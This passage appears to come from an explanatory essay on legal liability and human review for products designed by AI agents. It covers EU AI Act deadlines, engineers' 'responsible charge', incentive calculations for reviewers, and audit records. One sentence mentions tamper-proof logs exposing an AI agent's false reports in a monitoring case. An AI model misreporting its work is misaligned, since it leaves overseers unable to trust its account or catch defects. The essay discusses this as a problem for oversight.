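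The EU AI Act's strict duties do not apply yet. They start on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the July amendment moved the AI requirements for machinery into that sector's own rules. The European Commission has until August 2028 to write those requirements.

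The Act does cover the language models behind many agents. According to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*, developers of these models must already document them and give information to companies that build on them. This information could help a company choose a model, but it does not show whether a particular bracket is safe.

### What a signature requires

For some designs, the law also requires a qualified person to take responsibility. American states license professional engineers, who sign and seal plans for structures such as bridges. The engineer must usually have been in "responsible charge" of the work, meaning that they directly controlled and personally supervised it. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbids engineers to sign plans that they did not direct and control, or plans on subjects in which they lack competence.

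The society's ethics board applied these principles to AI in its Case 24-02. An engineer had used unfamiliar AI drafting tools and checked the plans only superficially. The client found wrong dimensions and missing safety features. The board held that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge, though it did not object to the use of AI itself.

This standard allows engineers to use design agents, but probably not to approve a finished plant design after an afternoon's reading. An engineer who set the task, approved the acceptance rules, examined the main loads and resolved every open finding could more credibly claim to have directed the work. The standard does not specify a number of hours or a detection rate, so engineers cannot easily know in advance how much review is enough.

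Many products never receive a licensed engineer's signature. Most American states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers from licensing, so the person who approves a television bracket usually needs no licence. This approval is an internal decision, and its value depends on how the company organizes the review.

An engineer's signature is weak evidence that a design is correct. Tan writes that a recorded human acceptance gives a design authority but does not make it right. Even a full review helps later investigators only if the reviewer records what she checked and against which requirement. A signature would be more informative if the engineer listed what she had verified herself, what she had left to programs and what nobody had checked.

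### Whether liability makes people check better

Göpfert and colleagues expect people who are not responsible for the result to neglect supervision. Lijo's model can be used to estimate how large this effect could be. In the model, an escaped defect causes 600 minutes of later work, so checking saves time overall if more than 0.85% of drafts are defective. If the reviewer has to do only a tenth of that work, or 60 minutes, checking saves her time only if more than 5 / (60 − 10), or 10%, of drafts are defective. Making her responsible for all of the later work would bring her threshold back to 0.85%.

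However, liability cannot make a review effective when the reviewer has too little time. Suppose a defect takes ten hours to find on average, instead of five minutes, and the reviewer has one hour per design. With Lijo's search process, she finds it only about 10% of the time (1 − e^(−1/10)). A larger penalty helps only if it leads her to demand more time or refuse to sign, and her employer may allow neither.

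In that case, the engineer's main function is to take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. It is unfair to the engineer and can make products less safe, because a company that can blame her has less reason to pay for a better test. Personal liability also would not have given Sumner time to read every line of the Bun port.

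In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, European trade union officials Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue that accountability for AI in factories and warehouses should rest with those who design, make and deploy it, not with workers. They describe a forklift driver whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognize a colleague. The same reasoning applies to a junior engineer who has to approve an agent's design without the time or tools to test it.

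It therefore makes more sense to put most of the liability on the company, as the EU directive does. The company decides how many designs to release, how long reviewers get and whether to build a test rig. Since careful review is no defence if the product is defective, the company gains from whatever prevents injuries, whether or not it involves an engineer's sign-off. Individual engineers can still be held responsible for things within their control, such as approving a design without opening the file or hiding a failed test.

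Liability also gives companies only a limited incentive to make safe products. A start-up may be bankrupt by the time its products fail, and managers may care more about this year's sales than about a claim in eight years. The incentive is also weak where the directive excludes the damage. For these reasons, and because compensation cannot undo a serious injury, dangerous products still need compulsory tests before sale.

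### Labels and audit records

Since August 2026, the AI Act has required developers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form, with some exceptions. According to Legal 500, systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to comply. The rule could cover a rendering of a bracket or its written datasheet. It is less clear whether it covers a CAD model, and it does not require a label on the bracket itself.

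Labeling products "designed by AI" would probably achieve little for buyers, because the label could describe a bracket that engineers have tested to destruction or one that nobody has examined. It might also push companies to conceal their use of AI, or to have a person change one dimension to avoid the label. Buyers would learn more from a statement of which loads the company tested. However, a mark in the design files could be valuable to investigators, because it would let them compare failures of AI-made and human-made parts.

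Al-Refai and colleagues go further on audit records, calling for traceable tool use, logs that reveal tampering, version histories of the rules that agents follow, and clear boundaries of responsibility. They also distinguish testable explanations of an agent's behaviour from stories that justify the result afterwards. A log that the agent cannot edit would expose false reports like the one in OpenAI's monitoring case.

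Tan's framework also includes a record for each unit of work that lists the requirement, the approved rule for checking it, the role of AI and the evidence. For the bracket, the record would show that the rule assumed 30 kg at 0.4 m, which version of the program ran the check, and who approved that load. An investigator could then tell whether the agent had misread the requirement or the engineers had written the wrong one.

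The law gives companies only a partial incentive to keep such records. If a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes a defect, but the company only has to disclose evidence it has. A company that never kept the agent's logs cannot be made to produce them, though a court may still presume a defect if complexity makes the claim too difficult to prove. Detailed logs can also help the claimant, for example by showing that an agent warned about a load and nobody reacted. Regulators who want companies to keep these records will probably have to require it.

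The AI developer may hold some of the evidence. Under Germany's new act, courts can also order third parties such as software providers to disclose evidence, according to A&O Shearman. Third parties can refuse to reveal trade secrets, and if they do, the court does not presume that the product was defective. A manufacturer should therefore keep its own copy of the instructions given to the AI system, the tool results and the final files for at least the ten years in which people can normally claim. When a claim is made, the model that designed the product may no longer be available, and even if it is, running it again might produce a different design.
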